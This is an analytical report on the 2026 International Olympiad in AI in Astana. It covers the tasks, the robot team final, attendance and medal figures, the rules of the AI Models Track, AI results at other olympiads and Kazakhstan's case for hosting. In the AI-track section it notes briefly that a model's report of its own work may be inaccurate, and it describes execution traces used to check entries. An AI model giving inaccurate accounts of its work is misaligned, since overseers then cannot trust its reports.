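The first day's word search closely resembles Concepts, a problem from Beijing. *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), from an IOAI solution repository, summarises the problem. The student's program received a target word, a list of words that included it, and a list of possible hints such as "Box", "Weapon", "Society" and "Fire". It had to submit four sequences of at most ten hints. A language model on the judges' server used the hints to make its ten best guesses, and the program scored more points when the model assigned higher confidence to the target.

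A good program looks for hints that together separate the target from other possible answers, even if each hint alone is not the closest match. If the target is "cannon", the hint "Weapon" fits "sword" and "bow" just as well, but adding "Fire" makes both less likely. An obvious approach is to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings, and choose the hints closest to the target, but those hints may fit other words equally well. The rules allowed language models with fewer than a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, so contestants could also use a small model to imitate the guesser and test their hints before submitting them. The repository's write-up begins with an approach from Australia and Brazil that earned only about 16 points, so even scoring clearly above the baseline was not easy.

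Twenty Questions is the same game, but with the program as the guesser. The word search in Astana probably developed from it, as the robot problem did from the delivery robot. If so, the audio problem would be the sequel to the third at-home problem.

The jury's method for scoring the logos is less clear. The syllabus covers two ways of generating images, and a computer can check whether a new image resembles a set of real ones. But a program that returned copies of the real images would score very well on resemblance, so the score presumably also depended on variety.

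### From simulation to robots

The Team Challenge was the only contest in which teammates worked together. It used robots from Galbot, a Chinese robotics company. Teams prepared at home from 10 July, and on 3 August they all spent five hours programming simulated robots. The ten best teams then adapted their programs to physical robots at Alem.ai and competed there on the morning of 7 August. Astana Hub reported that the finalists also had to present their solutions to an international jury.

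The finalists had less than the official three days, 4 to 6 August, for this. The organisers announced the top ten after 5 p.m. on 4 August, and everyone was in the second individual round until 3 p.m. on 6 August, so the finalists had one evening, one full day and one late afternoon. While the other contestants played football, finalists who used all of their time had little rest before the second round, which counted for half of their individual score.

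A program that works perfectly in simulation can easily fail on a real robot, because a simulator is a simplified model of the world. Suppose a robot has to drive three metres to a table and pick up a box. In the simulator it faces exactly the right way, but in the hall its heading is off by two degrees, so it arrives about 10 centimetres to one side. If it drives at half a metre per second and its camera and motors take 0.2 seconds to react, it also travels 10 centimetres further than the program expects. Either error is enough to make the gripper miss the box.

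Physical contact widens the difference between simulation and reality, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Simulators are fairly good at modeling how solid objects move through empty space, but much less reliable at predicting how a cardboard box slips between two rubber fingers. The lighting in the hall can also cause errors in a vision model trained only on rendered images.

The gap is a kind of overfitting, because the program has adapted to the simulator instead of to leaves on a grey table. The remedies are also similar to those for overfitting. A team can randomly vary the simulator's friction, lighting and delays so that the program can't rely on any one setting. Or it can make the robot look again and correct its course as it approaches the table, so the two-degree error hardly matters.

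Having fewer attempts is perhaps the hardest change for students to get used to. In a simulator, a team can run the same program hundreds of times and start again after every crash. With physical robots, it has to put everything back in place, check that nothing is broken and wait its turn, and in the final ten teams shared three hours.

A team could lose the final because of a worn wheel or a patch of sunlight. Since each team had only a few runs, the ranking of the finalists must have depended partly on luck. The simulation round is probably the fairer test of programming because every team can face the same conditions, though the final is a better test of whether the program is useful.

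### What the tasks leave out

Central University helped to train the Russian team. Its rector, Yevgeny Ivashkevich, said in AI Alliance's press release that the students' practice problems closely mirrored those facing researchers and engineers. This is fair as far as methods go, because people who work in AI do adapt existing models, look for flaws in data and investigate why a good score is misleading. The individual rounds test these skills well and quickly, on problems that the students haven't seen before.

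Contestants cannot train a large language model in six hours with limited computing power, so they mostly work with models that others have built. They also cannot spend weeks testing whether a promising idea holds up, as most research requires. Students who are slow but thorough may therefore place lower than their research ability warrants.

Six problems are also a small sample of a large field. A student who is excellent with images but has never worked with audio could miss a medal because of one audio problem. Combining the scores from two days reduces this kind of luck but can't remove it.

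The contest barely tests students' understanding of how AI affects people. Contestants in Astana could attend a UNESCO lecture on AI on 5 August, but it did not count toward their scores. The problems on fooling image models and detecting machine-written text both raise questions about misuse, but a student could get full marks on both without considering those questions.

The contest's largest omission is the work done before coding. In Astana, the scientific committee had already chosen the questions and metrics and collected the data. In a real project on diseased leaves, somebody has to ask the farmers what they need. They may lose the harvest if the model misses an infection, while a false alarm means a second look at a healthy plant. If so, plain accuracy is the wrong metric, and the most accurate model may not be the one a farmer should use.

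## Attendance and medals: what the records show

About 440 students competed for medals in Astana, and some 30 more probably took part in GAITE, the easier contest for newcomers. Published counts range more widely, from 440 to about 500 people and from 95 to 110 countries and territories. IOAI's page on the Astana olympiad gives no head count, so the best figures come from national education authorities.

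### Counting the students

Singapore's Ministry of Education reported 440 participants from 95 countries in *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (2026). Vietnam's education ministry put attendance at 471 students and 108 national and territorial teams, according to *7 Vietnamese students win medals at International AI Olympiad* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026). Turkey's science council, TÜBİTAK, reported 473 students from 108 countries in *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI Alliance reported 465 students from 105 countries.

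The medal count helps explain the difference. The organisers awarded 37 golds, 73 silvers and 110 bronzes, 220 in all. Under IOAI's 2025 rules, at least half of the contestants in the main contest get a medal, so 220 medals mean at most 440 contestants. The cut-offs for gold and silver also fit a total of 440. A twelfth of 440 is 36.7, which rounds up to 37 golds, and a quarter is 110, the number of golds and silvers together. If the same rules applied in 2026, the main contest had 440 contestants, and the higher counts must include students who weren't competing for medals.

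Those were most likely the GAITE students, who would have numbered 31 to 33, or about eight full teams. The gap of 13 between 95 and 108 countries is harder to explain, because IOAI listed only seven GAITE countries and territories at the end of June. Countries could still switch between the two contests then, so a few more may have moved to GAITE and brought fewer than four students each.

AI Alliance's figure may be the same count without the Russian team. It wrote that the team competed against 465 students, and adding the eight Russians gives 473, which is TÜBİTAK's number. But the match could be a coincidence, since AI Alliance also seems to have used 465 as the total when it calculated the olympiad's growth.

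The figure of 500 is the least useful. DKNews.kz reported around 500 participants, mentors and jury members from 106 countries, but 471 students and one adult leader for each of 108 delegations make 579 people, not counting the jury. Astana Hub reported about 500 participants from 110 countries and territories. Before the event, DKNews' *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad* had said the organisers expected those same numbers, so Astana Hub may have repeated the forecast.

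### Which countries came

By the end of June, 106 countries and territories had registered. IOAI listed them all on a slide and marked some in red because of registration problems, so not all were certain to attend.

Other countries signed up later. AI Alliance lists Argentina, Denmark, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that competed, and none of the four was on the June list. If all four came and the total was 108, at least two of the 106 countries on that list did not attend. Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) gives a total of 103, which would mean at least seven did not. Some may have had trouble getting visas, as 125 applicants had filled in the organisers' visa form by the end of June. The totals may also differ partly because sources vary in how they count places such as Hong Kong, Puerto Rico and the Isle of Man,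 which have their own teams but are not states.

The list shows no sign of a boycott. Russia and Ukraine had both registered, as had Israel and Iran. Canada is the most noticeable absence, since it won medals in both rounds of the 2024 olympiad, but it could have registered late like the other four.

The June registration list named the Russian team as "Russia", but it doesn't show which flag the team had in Astana. IOAI's *2024 Results & awards* lists that year's winning team as "Letovo", after a school in Moscow, and does not include Russia among the medallists. The results don't explain the name, which may have had to do with the war in Ukraine. After the war began, the mathematical olympiad made Russian students compete as individuals instead of as a national team. AI Alliance nevertheless counts 2024 as the first of three Russian victories in a row.

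### How much the olympiad grew

AI Alliance put the growth since Beijing at 64 per cent, which matches an increase from 284 students to 465. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025) and NTU Singapore's *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025) both give 284 as the number of contestants in Beijing. But the ministry specifies that the 284 took part in the individual contest, while the 465 almost certainly include GAITE students.

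*Russian teens sweep gold at global AI contest*, a report by the Russian broadcaster RT archived on News Sniffer, gives a higher figure for Beijing of 310 students from 61 countries and regions. Growth from 310 to 500 would be 61 per cent, but 500 was a round number.

A better comparison uses the same group in both years, and it still shows very fast growth. The main contest grew 55 per cent, from 284 to 440 students, and the total grew about 53 per cent, from about 310 to 473.

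| | Burgas 2024 | Beijing 2025 | Astana 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | 32 | 61 | 108 |
| Students competing for medals | up to 164 | 284 | 440 |
| All students | up to 164 | about 310 | about 473 |

The Burgas figure is based on the assumption that each of the 41 teams had at most four students. BTA's *Bulgaria Wins One Gold, Two Bronze Medals in 1st International AI Olympiad* gives more than 200 participants, which must include adults. IOAI (2025) reports that the number of contestants doubled between Burgas and Beijing, which fits the lower figure much better.

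The number of countries grew by 77 per cent between Beijing and Astana, faster than the number of students. The average number of students per country fell from about 5.1 to 4.4, probably because many of the newcomers brought only one team or part of one.

According to AI Alliance, the IOAI is now second only to the mathematical olympiad in size. Figures from Singapore's ministry for the summer of 2026 mostly support this, with 666 students in mathematics, over 400 in physics, 375 in informatics, 363 in chemistry and 302 in biology. Apart from mathematics, only physics might have been larger than the IOAI, which had 440 students. The IOAI was this large partly because of the second teams. If each of the 95 countries had been limited to four students, at most 380 could have taken part, about as many as in informatics.

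Kazakhstan deserves credit for accommodating all the participating countries, but it probably had little to do with the growth in their number. That number had already nearly doubled between Burgas and Beijing, and many of the 2026 newcomers would presumably have gone to Abu Dhabi too.

### The medals

Artem Gorokhov, a tenth-grade student from St Petersburg, won the individual contest. Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan came second and Shao Zixi third, according to DKNews.kz.

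Russia won seven golds and a bronze. Poland's eight students won four golds and four silvers. Every student from Kazakhstan also won a medal, for a total of two golds, two silvers and four bronzes, according to DKNews' *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall*. Seven of Vietnam's eight students won medals.

| Team | Gold 2025 | Silver 2025 | Bronze 2025 | Gold 2026 | Silver 2026 | Bronze 2026 |
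|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Poland | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kazakhstan | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Vietnam | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Singapore | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The 2026 figures come from each country's own ministry, media or training organisation. These sources all have an interest in reporting good results, but a medal would be hard to invent because the organisers present the medals in front of a hundred other delegations.

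AI Alliance ranked China second, between Russia and Poland, but did not list its medals. If the ranking counts golds first, China must have won at least five. A country can enter at most eight students, so with four golds China could at best have added four silvers, which would only have tied it with Poland.

Turkey won three silvers. Saudi Arabia won three medals, bringing its total over the years to seven, according to Ajel News' *Saudi team wins three medals at 2026 International AI Olympiad in Astana* (2026). Earlier results give some idea of the level of Iran and Kyrgyzstan, which had both registered for Astana. Iran's team won a bronze in the scientific round in 2024. Kyrgyzstan won one bronze in Beijing and placed 45th of 73 teams, according to The Caspian Post's *Kyrgyz Schoolboy Wins Bronze at International AI Olympiad in China*.

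All of these country rankings are unofficial. The IOAI's 2025 rules provide for medals, trophies and certificates but not a ranking of countries, and DKNews calls Kazakhstan's sixth place unofficial. The way medals are counted can change a country's place. In Beijing, Kazakhstan shared second place with Poland, India and Vietnam if one counts only golds, as Astana Hub did. If silvers break the tie, Kazakhstan and Vietnam drop to fourth.

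DKNews.kz reported special awards in the Team Challenge for New Zealand, Hong Kong and Brazil. These may not be the trophies, which go to the three highest-scoring teams under the 2025 rules. Russia, which dominated the individual contest in both years, won a silver in the team round in Beijing, according to HSE University.

### Did Kazakhstan have a home advantage?

Kazakhstan's students had no long flight, jet lag or visa to worry about in Astana, and the food was familiar. This may have earned them a few extra points in a six-hour contest that began the morning after a five-hour one.

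Kazakhstan's medal results show little effect from hosting, though. It won seven medals in Beijing and eight in Astana, with one fewer gold in Astana. With three points for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze, it scored 14 both times. It had eight students in both years, and the host got no extra places in Astana, since Russia, Poland and Vietnam also sent eight.

Even the extra medal could easily be luck. In Beijing, seven of the eight Kazakh students won medals. If each student in Astana had the same seven-in-eight chance, with no home advantage, the probability of all eight winning medals would be (7/8)⁸, or 34 per cent.

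The larger field may also have helped. Medals go to the top half, so weaker newcomers make them easier for everyone else to win. In an extreme case, if all 284 students from Beijing returned and 156 newcomers all finished below them, the number of medals would rise from 142 to 220, and the share of returning students winning one would rise from half to 77 per cent. The real newcomers were surely not all that weak, but the effect goes in the same direction and doesn't depend on where the contest is held.

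Beketov rose from bronze in Beijing to second place at home, which is the best argument for a home advantage, although he had also had another year to practise and had been through the contest before. His teammate Sultanbi Isatai won gold both at home and away.

With so few students, one person makes a large difference to the ranking. If Beketov had made a bad mistake on one problem and won silver, Kazakhstan would have had one gold, three silvers and four bronzes. It would have been behind Vietnam and one bronze ahead of Singapore.

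The earlier hosts' results are more informative about home advantage. The golds that Astana Hub lists for Beijing add up to 24, which is a twelfth of 284, rounded up. Hong Kong won one of them and mainland China, the host, won none. A year later, competing abroad, China came second. There may be other reasons for this, such as better training or a stronger selection of students, but it is not what one would expect if competing at home helped a great deal.

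Bulgaria did rather better as host in 2024. Its two teams came 17th and 21st in the scientific round, but one of them won the practical round. The task was to use AI tools to design an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star. Votes by the other teams decided the final order of the top 11, although the jury had given slightly higher scores to teams from Poland and Australia. The Bulgarians may have made the most likeable video, but a task that involves a local singer and a vote leaves far more room for a home advantage than automatic scoring against correct answers.

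Astana's individual contest was of the second kind. A leaked problem could still have given the hosts an advantage, but there is no sign of a leak, and one would likely have produced more than two golds.

Kazakhstan's biggest improvement came before anyone had asked it to host. It took part in 2024 but won no medals in either round, then won seven in Beijing in 2025. The two years are not fully comparable because the 2024 medals went to whole teams. A fairer test will be whether Kazakhstan does about as well in Singapore in 2027, though several of its students will have left school by then.

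### Medals and ordinary schools

The medal table is a poor measure of how well countries teach AI, because the students who win medals have had a very unusual education. For the Russian team, the organisers brought 60 students from 23 cities to a qualifying competition, picked the best and gave them two months of intensive training on individual programmes. Their coaches included AI researchers and two grandmasters of Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Two of the seven golds went to students from the same school in Novosibirsk.

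Singapore's medals are just as concentrated. Its seven medallists came from four schools, and five of them attended either Raffles Institution or NUS High School of Mathematics and Science. A country could do very well at the IOAI with a handful of schools like these and no AI lessons anywhere else, or teach AI well to every teenager and still win nothing because nobody had trained a team for the contest.

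Measuring how well a country's schools teach AI would require testing a random sample of its students, as the international PISA survey does for 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Medals are better evidence about the training of a few very strong students, and even then several years of results are much more reliable than one. Between the Beijing and Astana olympiads, Vietnam went from three golds to two and Singapore from two to one, but these drops are not good evidence that either country's schools got worse.

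## AI systems on the same problems

While the students sat their individual rounds on 4 and 6 August, AI systems could attempt the same six problems remotely. IOAI called this contest the AI Models Track, or IOAI², and ranked the systems separately from the students. An AI system here means a model and the software that lets it write and run code and submit solutions.

By early December 2026, IOAI did not appear to have published the ranking, the award list or the final report it had promised. However, the public rules give a fairly good idea of what the results could and couldn't show, and other olympiads give some idea of how the entrants probably did.

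### How the track worked

Each session lasted six hours and had three problems, as in the students' contest. Under IOAI's rules for the track, entrants received the problems when the students started, so no system could have seen them in training. Each system could make up to 50 submissions per problem through Kaggle, which ran and scored the code.

IOAI wanted each submission to run for less than 30 minutes. A system that used all 150 submissions in a session could average only 2.4 minutes for each if Kaggle ran them one after another. The cap of 50 submissions therefore probably mattered most on problems where a model trains quickly.

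IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a web page for entrants, limited submitted code to standard hardware with a single graphics processor, but this limit didn't apply to the system that wrote the code. Entrants ran their systems on their own machines, which could be any size, and a system could consist of many agents working at once. Each student in Beijing worked alone with one graphics processor. On a problem like the one with the diseased leaves, a company could perhaps run 200 copies of its model, let each try a different approach and submit only the most promising results. The published rules don't seem to forbid this.

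To account for these differences, IOAI required entrants to state whether their system used the internet, search tools, several agents, private tools or prompts written by people. IOAI also expected them to publish the running time, cost in dollars and number of tokens, and planned to use these figures to break ties.

A person could start the system with a short prompt from IOAI. If the system stopped by itself, the person could enter another standard prompt to make it continue. People could also watch the output and restart a failed service, but they couldn't correct the system's work or give it hints.

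Within 30 minutes of the end of each day, the system had to write a short report on every problem. IOAI promised to publish all of these reports. They could be very useful to students, who would see which ideas a system tried and which it dropped. But a language model's account of its own work is not always accurate, so a reader would ideally check the report against a record of what the system did.

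### Entrants, fees and pseudonyms

An organisation could enter up to three systems, at most one of which could use an unreleased model. The first system was free, as was the second for sponsors of the olympiad, and each further system cost 25,000 euros. Organisations did not have to send anyone to Astana, but they could send an observer for 1,700 euros.

IOAI allowed each entrant three systems, but in organisations with more than 500 employees it counted each unit under its own vice-president as a separate entrant, and gave Google DeepMind as an example. A company with five such units could have entered fifteen systems.

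Each organisation could also nominate someone for the track's jury, subject to approval by the IOAI's jury and Board. This gave competitors an unusual role in judging, although the scientific committee and the Board kept the binding decisions. The nominees may well understand the systems better than the regular jurors. It is unclear whether a nominee could have checked a rival's entry.

Entrants were to receive their results privately within 24 hours of each session. They then had 48 hours to choose whether to appear on the leaderboard under their own name or a pseudonym. They couldn't withdraw after taking part, and a pseudonymous entry couldn't win a medal.

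Because entrants saw their results before choosing whether to be named, the names on the leaderboard would mostly belong to systems that did well. If ten systems took part and the bottom four used pseudonyms, readers would learn that four systems had done worse than the six named ones, but not whose they were. This is still better than the usual situation, in which a company can choose not to publish a poor result.

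Anyone who wanted a medal had to give the jury confidential execution traces. These are timestamped records of the model's inputs and outputs, including its tool use, the output of its code and any instructions people had written for it. The jury could use them to check whether a person had corrected the model during the session. Entrants could in principle edit the traces before submitting them, but it would be hard to fake several hours of steps that also matched Kaggle's own record of the submissions.

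### Where the rules and the web page differ

The rules document gave 15 July as the registration deadline, while the web page gave 27 July, with expressions of interest due a week earlier. IOAI had most likely extended the deadline, since the web page set out the later timetable in detail. IOAI's *Rules & Format* allowed updates before the event if they didn't substantially change the format.

The rules document and the web page also differ on awards, and this difference is harder to resolve. Under the rules document, only open-weight models (those anyone can download) and other publicly accessible models could win, because the jury had to be able to reproduce their results. An unreleased model would be ranked for reference but receive no award. On the web page, IOAI required a verified score under the organisation's own name and did not exclude unreleased models.

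The page and the rules document described different kinds of check, since a juror can read the traces of an unreleased model without being able to run it. The two could still be read as separate conditions that both applied. They also differed on the prize, which was a certificate in one and an official medal in the other. IOAI does not appear to have said which version it applied.

Companies often use unreleased models in contests, which could decide who wins. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems and an experimental OpenAI model solved the remaining one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

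### What the ranking measures

IOAI compared each AI system's score on a task with the best AI score on that task. It then ranked the entries by percentile, roughly the share of the field that an entry beats.

Take two invented tasks with scores out of 100. On one, the best system gets 90 and the next gets 81. On the other, the best gets 40 and the next 36. Since

81 / 90 = 36 / 40 = 0.9,

both tasks give the systems 100 and 90 points. In the first case they nearly solved the problem, and in the second they mostly failed. If the average student scored 60 on both tasks, the two systems beat the average student easily on one and lost badly on the other, and the ranking would look exactly the same.

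The students' formula from Beijing handles this better because it also uses the committee's own score. With a committee score of 95 on both tasks and baselines of zero, the two systems would get 47 and 42 points on the hard task, compared with 100 and 90 on the easy one.

Percentiles lose even more information. Five systems with 100, 99, 98, 97 and 20 points get the same percentiles as five with 100, 60, 50, 40 and 20. A gold in the AI Models Track therefore can't be compared with a student's gold. A system could win gold with a score below the student average, or win no medal despite outscoring every student.

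Even a complete final report might not settle the matter. IOAI said it would publish no individual scores except the percentiles, and that it would make any comparison with students itself, "in bounded form". It promised to release the problems and data within six weeks of the olympiad, by 19 September, so that anyone could run a model on them. But comparing the results with the students' would require the students' raw scores, and newer models may have been trained on the problems.

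### The missing results

The rules document allowed three weeks from 10 August for further submissions, then up to three more weeks for the committee, the jury and the Board, so the results were due by about 21 September. The timetable on the web page was looser. It allowed entrants a few weeks to submit their traces and the jury up to four more weeks, so the process could have run into October.

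There is also no public list of entrants. In July, IOAI wrote that several major AI labs had expressed interest, which did not commit them to entering. On 5 August, the day after the first session, The Times of Central Asia described the track as part of the programme but named no participants. Few organisations may have entered, or the checks may have taken longer than planned. Without published entrants, scores or costs, the best available evidence comes from other contests.

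### AI at the other olympiads

In informatics, the closest established olympiad, AI systems overtook the best students between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 students, with the same five hours and 50 submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. In August 2026, a system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600 while the olympiad was under way in Tashkent. It worked under the students' time limits and internet restrictions, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). The best of the nearly 400 students, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

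Ultra-CC's developers had adapted it for this contest. In later runs with their standard method, it averaged 521.72, and the weakest run scored 495.0, just below Xu's score. The live result was therefore not due to luck, though the lead over the best student was fairly small.

That lead has since grown. In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard updated on 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100 per cent on three years of informatics problems, including those from Tashkent. They had no internet access and, unlike students, couldn't see a score before submitting their final program. Each test took roughly half an hour and cost an average of $5.31 for Gemini and $6.50 for GPT-6 Astra.

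The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested each of four models on the 2026 informatics problems, first in an ordinary coding agent and then in a longer workflow where a separate reviewer checks each solution and sends it back for repairs until it passes.

| Model | Ordinary agent | With review workflow |
|---|---|---|
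| GPT-5.6 Sol | 562 | 600 |
| Kimi K3 | 400 | 600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 347 | 411 |
| GLM-5.3 | 249 | 428 |

With the workflow, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 rose above the gold threshold of 361.12, and Kimi K3 went from almost 100 points behind the best student to a perfect score. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the workflow runs longer. Either way, a weaker model with better software could outrank a stronger one in the AI Models Track, so the ranking would be a poor guide to which model is best.

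Scores are much lower under less generous conditions. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three informatics olympiad tasks, with only one attempt per prompt and medium reasoning effort. Its average score ranged from 25 to 67 points out of 100, depending on the task. Students averaged about 37 or 38 points on each task, but they had five hours for all three and 50 submissions per task.

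In mathematics, models from Google and OpenAI first reached gold level in 2025, solving five of the six problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). In 2026, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks, as did only seven of the 666 students, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time.

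These results also depend on how the answers were marked. InternetUA also reported that an investor, Deedy Das, had tried four other models on the same problems and found that all four, including Kimi K3, scored 42 out of 42. When Zhang and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in an ordinary agent, it solved only four of the six problems. They gave no partial credit and required every proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so a correct argument in ordinary prose would have scored zero.

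AI systems improved just as quickly in physics. The best model in *HiPhO* (2025) scored 22.7 points on the 2025 physics olympiad, and 21 of the 37 gold medallists scored higher. On the 2026 problems, Zhang and colleagues' workflow got all 30 points, although a language model graded the solutions and people then checked the grades.

The linguistics olympiad is particularly useful because members of its own jury marked the AI answers. Students get a small amount of text in a language they have probably never seen and have to work out its rules. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of five AI entries on the 2026 problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the lowest gold score of 70.0, and would have come fourth in a field of 255. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached silver level with 60.5.

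Two other entries scored 5.9 and 2.5, which would have put them in the bottom 5 per cent. They came from an open competition in which the model had to run on one modest graphics processor and finish within 30 minutes. The AI Models Track applied its one-processor limit only to the submitted code, so its entrants could use models as large as Claude.

The jurors also noticed that students tended to find one compact set of rules for a whole problem, while the models reasoned question by question. Gemini, for example, explained the same colour words in two incompatible ways, partly because the researchers had asked for a separate explanation each time. A marker who looked only at the final answers would have missed the inconsistency.

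None of these olympiads requires contestants to train a model. A closer comparison is *When AI Designs AI* (2026), in which AI agents designed methods for six standard machine learning tasks. The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 configurations, eight of which were on a single task, recognising emotions in short texts. On a forecasting task, the best agent's error was 34.7 per cent higher than that of the best human method.

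That is a much harder standard than a student contest, because the human results came from researchers with no six-hour limit. The best systems in the AI Models Track probably did well enough for a student gold medal, since they had automatic scores to guide them and could try far more ideas than one person. The main reason for doubt is that the standard approach does badly on some IOAI problems, as it did on the word-hint problem in Beijing.

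### What a student contest is for

If a computer can solve olympiad problems for a few dollars each, it may seem pointless for teenagers to spend years learning to solve them. This objection is stronger for the IOAI than for the mathematical olympiad. Few people study olympiad geometry expecting to use it at work, but the IOAI's appeal rests largely on skills that researchers and engineers use, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work.

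The scientific committee has its own solution to each problem before the contest begins, so it does not need the students' answers. The contest is useful if it gets students to learn something worthwhile or helps universities find talented people, and an AI system's perfect score would not prevent either.

It is harder to say whether the skills will stay worthwhile. Somebody who supervises an AI system still has to notice when its leaf model has learned to recognise a grey table instead of leaves. Students learn this best by making the mistake themselves, which is a good reason to have them train models by hand. But that reason gets weaker as AI systems become better at finding their own mistakes, and it is a better argument for teaching the basics than for months of training for a medal.

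A medal should still reflect the student's ability, because contestants work in a supervised hall with limited help from AI. Cheating is easier in the earlier stages. Kazakhstan's 2026 selection began with an online round, where a student could use a strong model at home to advance in place of a better student. Countries can fix this by holding more of the selection in supervised rooms, but that costs money and makes it harder for students outside the big cities to take part.

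Practising with AI may also change which students do well in the contest hall. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines this for programming contests, using contestants' accounts on the practice site Codeforces. For the informatics olympiad, the estimated difference for students of the AI era was 18.1 points (standard error 18.0). The plausible range, about −17 to 53 points, is too wide to show whether AI has changed what the olympiad selects for.

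There is little sign so far that AI has discouraged students from competing. The IOAI's main contest grew by more than half in the year when AI systems overtook the best students in informatics. This is weak evidence because national organisations decide whether to send a team, and a loss of interest would probably show up first in the number of students entering national selections.

The IOAI responds to such worries by saying that the AI track is separate from the students' contest and has an educational purpose. The separation seems well designed, since AI systems can't take a student's medal and the organisers planned to present the AI awards apart from the main ceremony. Vals AI mentions reports that AI companies had pressed for quick confirmation of their results during an earlier mathematical olympiad. In Astana, entrants had until about the day after the students left to decide whether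 to use their names, so an official list was very unlikely to draw attention away from the closing ceremony.

Separate rankings don't resolve the objection about purpose, because it never depended on machines competing for medals. IOAI wrote in the rules that "AI models will never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity". That was already doubtful in August 2026 as a statement about scores on olympiad problems. IOAI also invited companies to show their models "alongside the world's leading young AI talents", which encourages people to compare the models with the contestants, although its scoring rules make that comparison impossible.

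The educational part of the answer is more convincing, but it depends on IOAI publishing the problems, the data and the reports it promised. A teacher could then put a system's report next to a student's solution and ask the class which contains the better idea, and why.

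## Kazakhstan's case for hosting: official statements and programmes

President Tokayev's speech at the opening ceremony on 3 August was largely about Kazakhstan's plans to go digital. He repeated the goal from the 2025 state-of-the-nation address of making Kazakhstan a fully digital state within three years, by 2028. He had also declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence, and he noted that the new constitution, in force since 1 July, commits the country to innovation.

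Tokayev cited Kazakhstan's 24th place among 193 countries in the UN's E-Government Development Index as evidence of progress, but called the work "only the beginning". The index combines online public services, telecommunications and the general level of education, so a high rank is a good sign that people can handle government paperwork by phone, but a poor guide to whether a country can train AI researchers.

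It will be hard to tell in 2028 whether Kazakhstan has reached its goal of becoming a digital state, because almost any improvement could fit Tokayev's description of one. In a speech in October, he described it as a progressive state that serves the people's interests, according to the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026).

*Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* reported that Tokayev also expected the olympiad to give a strong push to an international community of young AI researchers, and thought world-changing ideas might begin there. *Vremya* printed the same passages almost word for word, so both newspapers probably used the text from the president's office. Their reports are good evidence of what Tokayev said, but neither newspaper assessed his claims. Kazakh media seem to have published very little criticism of the olympiad.

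### Visibility

City officials made the boldest claim about the effects of hosting, writing on the city's website, astana.kz, before the event that it "strengthens Astana's position as an international hub". Astana Hub more cautiously wrote that hosting "reflects" the country's commitment to digital education and talented young people. That is easier to defend, because paying for an olympiad shows some commitment by the government, whatever happens afterwards.

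The federation had made its case for hosting before the offer of this olympiad became public. In El.kz's *Why does Kazakhstan need digital athletes?* (2026), published on 4 March, 17 days before Marinova's letter, the federation's general secretary, Danabek Kaliazhdarov, explained why he had wanted to host the 2024 world finals in university programming. He hoped that visitors would associate Kazakhstan with a major intellectual event instead of "an oil-based economy or stereotypes".

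This is a sensible aim, and the AI olympiad brought the right people for it, since some of the contestants will probably run laboratories or companies in twenty years. It is unclear whether a week in Astana changed what they think of Kazakhstan. The organisers could easily have found out by asking them the same few questions on arrival and departure, but no such survey has appeared.

The olympiad also competed for attention with other events in Astana. The Games of the Future, a tournament that combines physical sport with video games, was due there from 29 July to 9 August, according to GOV.KZ's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev Visits the Alem.ai Artificial Intelligence Center*. Those dates cover the entire olympiad. In the autumn, Astana held an AI hackathon that set a Guinness record for attendance, and received a visit from Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA. If foreign interest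 in Astana rises, it will be very hard to tell which of these events helped.

### Mussin's two jobs

At the olympiad, Mussin told the news agency Qazinform that programming and AI were becoming essential for anyone planning a career, but that deep knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology and other subjects "remains equally important". The Astana Times' *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition* (2026) took this to mean that olympiad success should complement higher education rather than replace it.

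Kaliazhdarov, the head of a programming federation, told El.kz that younger pupils begin with mathematics, logic and algorithms, and that AI builds on these. The federation has branches in 13 regions, writes teaching materials in Kazakh and runs a separate championship for computer science teachers. This championship may well matter more than another contest for students, because a good teacher reaches a new class every year.

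Mussin also chairs the management board of Kazakhtelecom, the national telecom operator, according to a collection of AI ministry news in GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026). Kazakhtelecom belongs to the group of the state's sovereign wealth fund and is building the next national supercomputer. Mussin, who led the olympiad's host organisation, therefore also runs a company that gains if the state spends more on AI. He isn't a neutral judge of the value of AI education, though he may be right about it.

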